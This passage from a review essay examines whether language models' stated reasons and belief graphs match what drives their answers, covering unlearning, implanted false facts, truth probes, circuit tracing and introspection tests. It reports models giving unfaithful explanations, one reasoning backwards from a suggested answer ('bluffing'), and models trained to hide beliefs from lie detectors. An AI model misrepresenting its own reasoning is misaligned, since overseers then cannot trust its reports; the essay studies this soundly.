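- The model had more than one good route to the answer. For example, it might know that kiwis are ratites and also that their wings are tiny, and either fact could be enough.
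- The explanation really was unfaithful.

The test can't distinguish between these, so 40% doesn't mean that the other 60% of chains were made up afterwards.

But the rates are a lower bound only if every changed answer resulted from removing what the step said, as Tutek and colleagues themselves note. Unlearning also does some general damage, and a chain with eight steps gives it eight chances to change the answer. With Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning a step changed 2.3% of the answers to other questions. If such accidents were independent, the chance of at least one in eight attempts would be

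1 − (1 − 0.023)⁸ ≈ 0.17

So up to 17 of the 44 percentage points could be accidental. The figures for single steps are more convincing, because unlearning a step changed the answer to its own question 19% of the time, about eight times as often as it changed the answer to another question.

That comparison is incomplete because the other questions were usually about different subjects. An edit might change more answers about the same subject, even answers that don't depend on the edited fact. When Hase and colleagues changed one fact about a person in BART, 52% of its answers to logically unrelated questions about that person changed, compared with 36% of its answers in general. A better control would be to unlearn a fact about kiwis that has nothing to do with flying.

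Some steps also state the answer itself. In one example from Tutek and colleagues, unlearning such a step made the model less confident in its answer, as did unlearning some of the background facts. If a model unlearns "so kiwis cannot fly", we should expect it to have trouble answering that kiwis cannot fly, however it reached that answer.

Stronger unlearning changes more answers. Tutek and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.93 between how thoroughly they unlearned the steps and how many chains counted as faithful, and take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is generally faithful. Their own data suggest a less flattering explanation. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 30 StrategyQA questions, with different strengths of unlearning:

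| Reduction in the step's probability | Other answers changed | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | 10% |
| 39% | 5% | 33% |
| 70% | 21% | 87% |
| 81% | 41% | 97% |

StrategyQA has yes/no questions, so a model that changes 41% of its answers is close to answering at random. Nearly every chain would count as faithful for such a model. Tutek and colleagues avoided this in their main results by choosing settings that left about 95% of the other answers unchanged, but the correlation also includes the damaged models.

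In cases where unlearning switched the model to the same new answer with and without reasoning, GPT-4o mini judged that the new reasoning supported a different answer from the old reasoning between 67% and 94% of the time. This shows that the edits affected more than which letter the model chose. But the reasoning would be expected to change in most of these cases, because the answer after reasoning had changed in all of them.

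#### People don't recognise the decisive steps

Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students who knew the field, rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answer, from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the step scores. When Tutek and colleagues excluded steps whose unlearning had made the model more confident, the correlation rose to 0.27. They conclude that the steps that most influence the model's answer don't seem plausible to people as reasons for it.

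That may be too strong. Only one person rated each step, so the ratings were noisy, and noise in either measure pushes a correlation towards zero. Still, the result is one more reason not to infer which premises the model relied on from people's approval of Entailer's proofs.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the same unlearning test to chains of thought that left out a hint. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a decisive step, for every kind of hint and every dataset. For Gemma 3 4B, fewer chains passed the unlearning test and more passed the test that replaces the reasoning with dots. So how faithful a model's reasoning looks can depend greatly on whether researchers change the weights or the text.

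### Training models to do better on each measure

Even if the two kinds of measure disagree about the same reasoning, they may still measure related things. To test this, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well on one measure and checked whether their scores on the others improved (*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*).

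Sun and colleagues had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each question, and scored each chain. They trained each model either to imitate its highest-scoring chain or to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one. The weight-based score was the share of steps that changed the answer when unlearned. The prompt-based scores came from cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake, replacing the reasoning with dots, and paraphrasing it. They also tracked, but did not train on, the measure that compares the question words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation.

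Training on the weight-based score improved a prompt-based score in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Training on a prompt-based score improved the weight-based score in 40 of 48 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weight-based score is the more reliable target.

The success rates, 85% and 83%, are very close, though, and the 85% leaves out one combination of model and training method on LogiQA that the 83% includes. The prompt-based measures differed more clearly from each other. On LogiQA, training on the test with dots improved the weight-based score about 79% as much as training on that score directly, while training on the test that cuts reasoning short improved it only about 23% as much. Training models to be sensitive to mistakes often made them worse at keeping the same answer after a paraphrase.

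All these gains were modest. Training on a prompt-based score raised the weight-based score by at most 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two kinds of score tend to rise together, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that either one measures faithfulness. Sun and colleagues say they did not test this, because nobody has a correct record of a model's reasoning to compare with. The scores may rise together simply because the reasoning states the relevant fact more often after training, which gives researchers something useful both to unlearn and to delete from the text. In one example, a model chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, while writing that spas might not improve health in general. After training, it connected the spa to the fact that rest is good for health.

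### Do changed facts spread to their consequences?

An edit test assumes that the edit also affects whatever depends on the edited fact. If an edited model can output that kiwis are not ratites while everything else it has learned about ratites still affects its answers, we learn very little from an unchanged answer about whether kiwis can fly.

In 2023, Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether edits to a model had what they called ripple effects. If an edit gives a man a new father, for example, the model's answers about his siblings should change too. The editing methods of the time often failed to produce such changes. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that needed the new fact as one of several steps. The models could usually recall the new fact but mostly failed to use it to answer these questions.

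Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and much more distant consequences. They tried to make it believe 24 false facts, from slightly surprising news to a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model for things this fact should affect, such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

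They compared three methods:

- **Telling the model in the prompt.** The model used the false fact in related tasks, but often gave it up when someone challenged it.
- **Direct editing of the weights.** They used AlphaEdit, a recent method that changes the weights tied to a particular statement. The edit often took hold for one aspect or consequence of the fact, but the model did not form a coherent set of beliefs around it.
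- **Training on invented documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web pages. The false fact usually spread to related questions and survived several rounds of argument with another model, except when it contradicted very basic knowledge.

Changed facts can spread far in a modern model, but how far depends heavily on the method used to change them. Direct editing uses the fewest resources, but this evidence suggests it would be a poor way to change one premise of a belief graph.

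The success of the documents is not clear evidence of inference, because the model may have read about some of the consequences instead of working them out. The researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which each fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications.

Models sometimes acted on an implanted fact in one setting and rejected it in another. The model trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. If a belief graph included that law as a premise, the premise's label would depend on whether the graph's builder gave the model physics problems or asked it to find the mistake.

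Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid the problem with the documents, though their method has a drawback. They trained one model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a short statement of its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then used that part of the prompt to state new false facts that the model had seen no documents about, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked questions such as how high above sea level Canada's capital is, or which North American capital is the highest.

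An answer counted as a success only if the model followed the false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences, the new model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the particular fact, except when the questions concerned events after the model's training data ended. It must have inferred many of these consequences itself.

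Because the false fact was in the prompt, the experiment shows that a model can draw fairly distant conclusions from a fact it accepts, but not that a change in the weights spreads in the same way. When a user insisted that a fact was wrong, the model was still more likely to keep it if it was in the weights than if it was in the prompt. However, training a model on documents about one false fact, which is the best method for spreading a change, also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river.

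All the experiments with implanted facts are also limited as tests of the route claim, because the training could create a route to the answer that did not exist before. Suppose researchers teach a model that the kiwi is a kind of pigeon, and it then answers that kiwis can fly. The model has used the new fact, but it may never have used the fact about ratites. Unlearning has less of this problem because it removes something and leaves the model with whatever else it was using.

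### An experiment on a belief graph

Nobody seems to have edited the premises of a query-based belief graph and compared the effect with that of editing matched, unrelated facts. Tutek and colleagues came closest, but their steps came from chains of thought and their controls were other questions. A version for a graph like REFLEX's could work like this:

1. Ask the model a question directly and record the probability of its answer. Then build the graph, but don't repair it, because the solver might replace some of the model's own labels.
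2. Choose a premise that supports the answer, such as "a kiwi is a ratite". Leave out premises that only restate the answer, such as "a kiwi is a flightless bird".
3. Choose a matched fact that plays no part in the argument, such as "a kiwi is native to New Zealand". The model should be about equally confident in both. Kassner and colleagues already store a confidence for every statement in the graph, which makes the matching easier.
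4. Make one copy of the model unlearn the premise and another copy unlearn the matched fact, to the same degree. Check each with paraphrases, a negation and an open question.
5. Ask both copies the original question, with none of the premises in the prompt.

The result for each premise would be a difference between two falls in probability:

premise effect = (fall after unlearning the premise) − (fall after unlearning the matched fact)

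Suppose the model gives "kiwis cannot fly" a probability of 0.95 (the numbers here are invented). If it unlearns that a kiwi is a ratite, the probability falls by 0.35, to 0.60. If it instead unlearns the matched fact, that kiwis are native to New Zealand, the probability falls by 0.10, to 0.85. The premise effect is the difference between the two falls, 0.25. Without the matched fact, we would have put the effect at 0.35 and counted general damage to facts about kiwis as support for the graph. Any one comparison would be noisy, so the researchers would need hundreds of questions and preferably several matched facts for each premise.

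The graph also predicts which other answers an edit should change. If the model relies on both premises, unlearning "ratites cannot fly" should weaken its answers about emus and ostriches as well as kiwis, while unlearning "a kiwi is a ratite" should affect only its answers about kiwis. An edit that damaged everything the model had learned about birds would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Researchers could also check whether the rules with the highest confidence have the largest effects. If they don't, the confidence in a rule is a poor indicator of how much the answer depends on its premises.

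An effect near zero would be harder to interpret, for the reasons Tutek and colleagues give. REFLEX often finds several arguments for the same answer, so the next step would be to unlearn all their premises together and compare the effect with that of unlearning the same number of matched facts. If the answer still didn't change, and the checks showed that the unlearning had worked, the model's real reasons would probably lie outside the graph. No change would be the correct result for a model that had only learned the phrase "flightless kiwi".

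A large effect would be the best evidence so far that a belief graph shows what an answer depends on, but it wouldn't show that the model combines the premises as the rule describes. The word "ratite" might just make "flightless" more likely, without any step that resembles an inference. To tell such an association from an inference, researchers have to look at what happens inside the network while it answers.

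## Evidence from inside the network: are the stated facts used?

When a language model processes "Can kiwis fly?", it computes a list of several thousand numbers for each word or part of a word, and updates that list at each of its several dozen layers. These numbers are the model's *activations*. The model computes its answer from the list at the last position in the prompt, so whatever affects the answer has to reach that position. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes. Unlike an edit to the weights, this affects only that run. Researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses information that a probe has found in the network.

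### What would make an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to mark most true statements as true, on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. Otherwise the state could not help explain why the model performs well. But on any usable test set, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners, so an accurate probe might be detecting one of those instead.

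*Coherence* requires that the state treats paraphrases alike, treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". This isn't enough on its own either, because the sentences that are true in some imaginary world are as coherent as the ones that are true in ours.

*Uniformity* requires that the same kind of state marks truth in every subject. If the state marking "true" differed between cities and plants, nobody could read the model's beliefs on a new topic.

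*Use* requires the model to draw on the state to work out its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for keeping dry in the rain, and researchers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

A belief graph consists of outputs, so strictly speaking it can't meet standards for internal states. Its builders can still apply two of the standards to its labels. They can check accuracy against known facts and measure coherence by counting broken rules before the solver repairs the graph. Uniformity is harder to establish, because a model asked the same yes/no question about every subject may not produce its "yes" in the same way each time. However many statements it contains, a graph can't show whether the model uses the stated facts, which is what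 the route claim is about.

Herrmann and Levinstein concede that it is also difficult to test inside the network whether a model uses a belief. True beliefs are as useful for deception as for honesty, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. This is less of a problem for simple science questions.

### Reading truth from activations

The simplest truth probe compares averages. Researchers record the activations for many true and many false statements, and subtract one average from the other:

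truth direction = average for true statements − average for false statements

Suppose each statement had only two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A new statement at (2.6, 4) is on the "true" side because 2.6 is above 2, the midpoint between 1 and 3. To remove the direction, researchers would give every statement the same first number and leave the second alone.

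In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained more complicated probes of this kind that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but the statements they used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes were trained on other negated sentences. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for positive statements about cities differed from the one for negative statements, which is some evidence against uniformity.

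*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the conclusion that probes fail on negation. It hypothesizes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and proposes to test this by training probes on positive statements and applying them to negative ones, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Newer evidence fits that hypothesis fairly well. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with models' own answers on negated statements about geography. He tested six models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a network trained on raw text into an assistant. In the table, a score of 0 means true and false statements were indistinguishable, a negative score means the model ranked them the wrong way round, and 4.54 is the maximum.

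| Model | Probe, before post-training | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in all six models, including those whose answers were poor or backwards. The Gemma figures before post-training are less reliable because those models seldom answered with "true" or "false". All six models contained the information, but several did not use it in their answers until they had further training.

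A probe trained only on simple positive statements did much worse. Before post-training, it got the negated statements backwards in OLMo 2 and Apertus. It seems to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After the first stage of post-training, a new probe of the same kind separated true from false negated statements in the correct direction, weakly in OLMo 2 and strongly in Apertus. This matters for our running example because "kiwis cannot fly" is a negated statement.

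The kind of probe that scored perfectly on city locations scored only about 2 on positive statements about a wide range of facts, not much better than the models' answers. The main limit there was the models' knowledge.

Laubrock also tested whether the activations affected the answers by copying them from a post-trained model into the version without post-training, at the positions after the statement and about halfway through the network. This completely repaired the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement itself, a little earlier in the network, transferred 82% of the improvement. The later layers of the model without post-training could evidently use a good representation of a negated statement when they received one.

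Information can also go unused in a fully trained assistant. Laubrock had models judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes and a simple classifier based on word sequences could tell the two apart, but the models' answers did not reflect the difference, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When he trained OLMo 2 on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, its answers became excellent on news but worse than chance on short chat messages. The cues it had learned to label "AI" in news apparently meant something different in chats.

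#### Does the reading respect entailment?

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on questions from EntailmentBank, the source of much of Entailer's training data. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Its premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The models were Llama 2 and OLMo, which are old and small, but this is one of the few experiments that test for something like a belief graph's rules inside a network.

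The probes responded to the premises. In Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on questions without premises gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted. However, replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated premises changed its output by about as much as the real premises did. For probes trained on questions with premises, the irrelevant text had roughly half the effect of the real premises.

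Schouten and colleagues then took premises that the prompt stated as correct and shifted their activations in Llama 2 13B towards "false". The probe's probability for the entailed answer fell by up to about ten percentage points, while its probability for contradicted answers rose. So the model's internal state for a premise influences its internal state for the conclusion, in the direction that logic requires.

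This is encouraging for belief graphs, but the premises were in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a model uses the same facts when the prompt doesn't state them. The instruction-trained version of OLMo was also more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent what it has just read as true, even against its own evaluation. A graph builder who puts the premises in the prompt may therefore be measuring the effect of asserting them. Schouten and colleagues also measured the change in the conclusion along the same truth direction they had used to move the premise, and did not test whether the model's answer changed.

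#### Does the reading stay the same?

Truth readings can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent information as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts mostly kept their status. The reading for a premise such as "a giraffe is a mammal" should therefore be fairly stable, unless the conversation is about how giraffes are classified. Pushing the activations along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

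Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that no probe can capture truth in general, even in principle. The argument uses a sentence about the probe, such as "the probe labels this sentence false", which is true if the probe labels it false and false if the probe labels it true. School science contains few sentences like that, so the argument hardly affects belief graphs, where the practical failures matter much more.

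### The scholar of 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested directly whether models use the information a truth probe reads. The result is a reason for caution about reading beliefs from a probe. Ghosh told models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, then asked them about false claims that people believed at the time.

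The models labeled between 3% and 6% of these falsehoods as true without the role, and between 41% and 89% in the role, depending on the model. The truth probes' outputs changed along with the answers, also classifying the falsehoods as true.

Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the role's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the role had changed what the model believed, at least temporarily, and the model had then answered from its new beliefs, this removal should have eliminated most of the effect.

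Suppose a model normally accepts 5% of the falsehoods and accepts 65% in the role, a rise of 60 points (the numbers are invented). A 13% reduction, the largest Ghosh found, would cut that rise to about 52 points, so the model would still accept about 57% of the falsehoods.

Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. He concludes that the effect comes mainly from another feature that the role also produces at that position. He got similar results when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

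The role seems to have changed the truth reading and the answer by largely separate routes. Anyone who saw only the high correlation would have concluded that the reading caused the answer. Similarly, if researchers replaced the yes/no labels in a belief graph with probe readings, those readings might predict the model's answers very well and still play little part in producing them.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in these four families but less certain about the mechanism. He used only linear probes, which detect truth along straight directions like the one in the example above. If a network also represents truth in a more complicated form, the answer might depend on that form, which would remain after those directions were removed. The experiment also measured only the change that the role produced, and a model answering without the role might rely on these directions much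 more.

Laubrock has some evidence that the truth direction affects a model's answers. In the two models he tested, pushing the activations along this direction changed the answers more than pushing them along control directions, but only after the first stage of post-training. Before that stage, it had no reliable effect. He treats this result as a consistency check, not independent proof. The result is compatible with Ghosh's finding, because pushing tests whether a direction can affect the answer, while removal tests whether the direction is necessary for it. An answer with several supports may change when one of them is pushed and still survive the removal of that support.

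The role-play experiment doesn't show whether the probes were detecting what is true or what the character would endorse, since a model may represent both. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates the two by comparing claims that people of an era believed with claims on the same topics that they would have rejected. Both kinds of claim are false by present-day standards, so any difference in the probe readings must come from the character's opinions.

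Similar problems affect lie detectors, which are meant to detect when a model's answer contradicts its beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four of them. Across 31 open models, all four worked better on more capable models when a prompt gave the model a reason to lie. The detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to have hidden beliefs, which they verified in the models' chains of thought. Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, at 82%, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible there. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

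### When an unstated fact does carry the answer

Some facts clearly affect an answer from inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing any reasoning.

Their method, *circuit tracing*, describes the activations in terms of *features*, patterns that tend to respond to a recognisable concept, and estimates how much each feature contributes to later ones. The question doesn't mention Texas, but features for Texas became active and, together with features for "capital", raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

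A belief graph for this answer would contain the premises "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas". The route claim is largely correct here, because the model represented the intermediate fact, and changing that fact changed the answer exactly as the premises imply. A general disturbance might have lowered the probability of "Austin", but it probably would not have produced the capital of California.

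The tracing also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so even in this very clean case the two premises were only part of the explanation. Cases this clean are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In another case, the model reasoned backwards from a suggested answer. The researchers asked it to multiply a difficult cosine by 5 and round the result down, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model could not compute the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied that by 5 to get 4. Circuit tracing showed that the suggested 4 had helped to produce the 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, an article about this research, describes such behaviour as bluffing.

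A belief graph would represent this answer much like the one about Dallas. "The cosine is 0.8" and "5 times 0.8 is 4" together entail the answer, and the model might well affirm both if asked. But the activations show that the conclusion influenced the premise, rather than the reverse.

#### How often can models combine facts silently?

Systems like REFLEX start from answers a model gives immediately, so two premises can have produced such an answer only if the model can combine them without writing anything down. Early models were bad at this unless they had seen the combination in training. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested newer models with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to connect those two facts. With no written reasoning,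 Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. GPT-4 got only about 10% of the two-step questions right.

The route claim is therefore more plausible for current models than for those of 2022, at least for short arguments. It remains doubtful that a model works through the deeper chains in a belief graph before answering. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the intermediate step, since it may have learned a shortcut, such as the phrase "flightless kiwi".

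### Can the model report what it used?

Asking a model which facts it relied on would be far easier than circuit tracing, but it would require *introspection*, the ability to report on its own internal states. Claude's explanation that it carried the one when it added 36 and 59 suggests that such reports can be wrong, though one example isn't conclusive.

Jack Lindsey devised a test of introspection in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). He injected a "thought" by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed anything. Because he knew what he had injected, he could check the answer. The news report *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes* gives success rates of at most 20% for the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1,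 at identifying the concept, and 42% for Opus 4.1 in a similar test that asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The effect disappeared if the injection came too early or too late in the network.

A year of further experiments has made these results look less impressive. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the picture "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looked like self-knowledge. He adds that outsiders cannot directly test the most promising models, so the companies that own them would have to show that they are different.

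One such factor is that an injection may make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* checks for this by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection, and argues that current open models do not meet its criteria for introspection. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* is more positive. Its model almost always denied noticing an injection, but the injection made "yes" very slightly more probable. Telling the model about introspection made this increase much larger, but vague, poetic remarks about echoes had a similar effect, so it isn't clear what the information contributed.

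Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training questions, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one answer over the rest, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would tend to report high confidence in it. The confidence numbers in a belief graph may therefore be unreliable, especially when a premise is outside the subjects on which the model learned to judge statements.

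Even if a model could reliably detect injected concepts, that would be far from enough to support the route claim. A model might correctly report that it was representing ratites when it answered the question about kiwis, but be unable to report accurately whether that representation affected its answer.

### Matching premises to features

The Dallas experiment suggests how to test a belief graph against a model's internal activity. The graph for kiwis mentions ratites, but the question "Can kiwis fly?" does not. Researchers could look for features that respond to ratites in ordinary text and check whether they become active when the model answers the question immediately. If they do, the researchers could replace that activity with activity for gulls. If the model's answer depends on the kiwi being a ratite, this swap should make the model more likely to answer that kiwis can fly. As a control,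 the researchers could make an equally large swap that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing New Zealand with Iceland.

Nobody seems to have done this for a whole graph, and most premises would be harder to match to features than Texas. A feature usually corresponds to a concept, whereas a premise is a complete statement. Activity in a ratite feature while the model processes text about kiwis could reasonably count as a match for "a kiwi is a ratite". But "ratites cannot fly" describes a connection between two concepts, which the model may store in its weights without any corresponding activity. "Mammals give live birth" is even harder to match because it doesn't specify how many mammals it covers. The network might connect different mammals to live birth with different strengths, none of which would capture the meaning of the sentence.

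Features are also imperfect units. The methods that learn them from activations may split one concept into several features, such as one for living ratites and another for fossils. A feature for kiwis may also absorb the fact that they are ratites, so that the ratite feature stays inactive on the question being studied. Researchers who looked only at the ratite feature would then wrongly conclude that the fact played no part. Learned features also miss some of the activity entirely.

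One response is to go back to *neurons*, the network's built-in units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations about as compactly as learned features. They also developed a way to trace circuits through neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to study how models recall facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found several paths to the same fact and usually had to change many neurons before a model got the fact wrong. As with unlearning, blocking one path may therefore leave the answer unchanged, and blocking all of them risks damaging other facts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps produce the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, so switching it off to remove one fact could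 also weaken the other.

They did find that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so the matching looks feasible but laborious. For a single answer, it would probably give a set of proportions, with perhaps a third of the effect going through ratites, some through the kiwi's tiny wings and the rest through the familiar phrase. Current belief graphs cannot record these proportions, because the number on a rule measures only confidence in the entailment.
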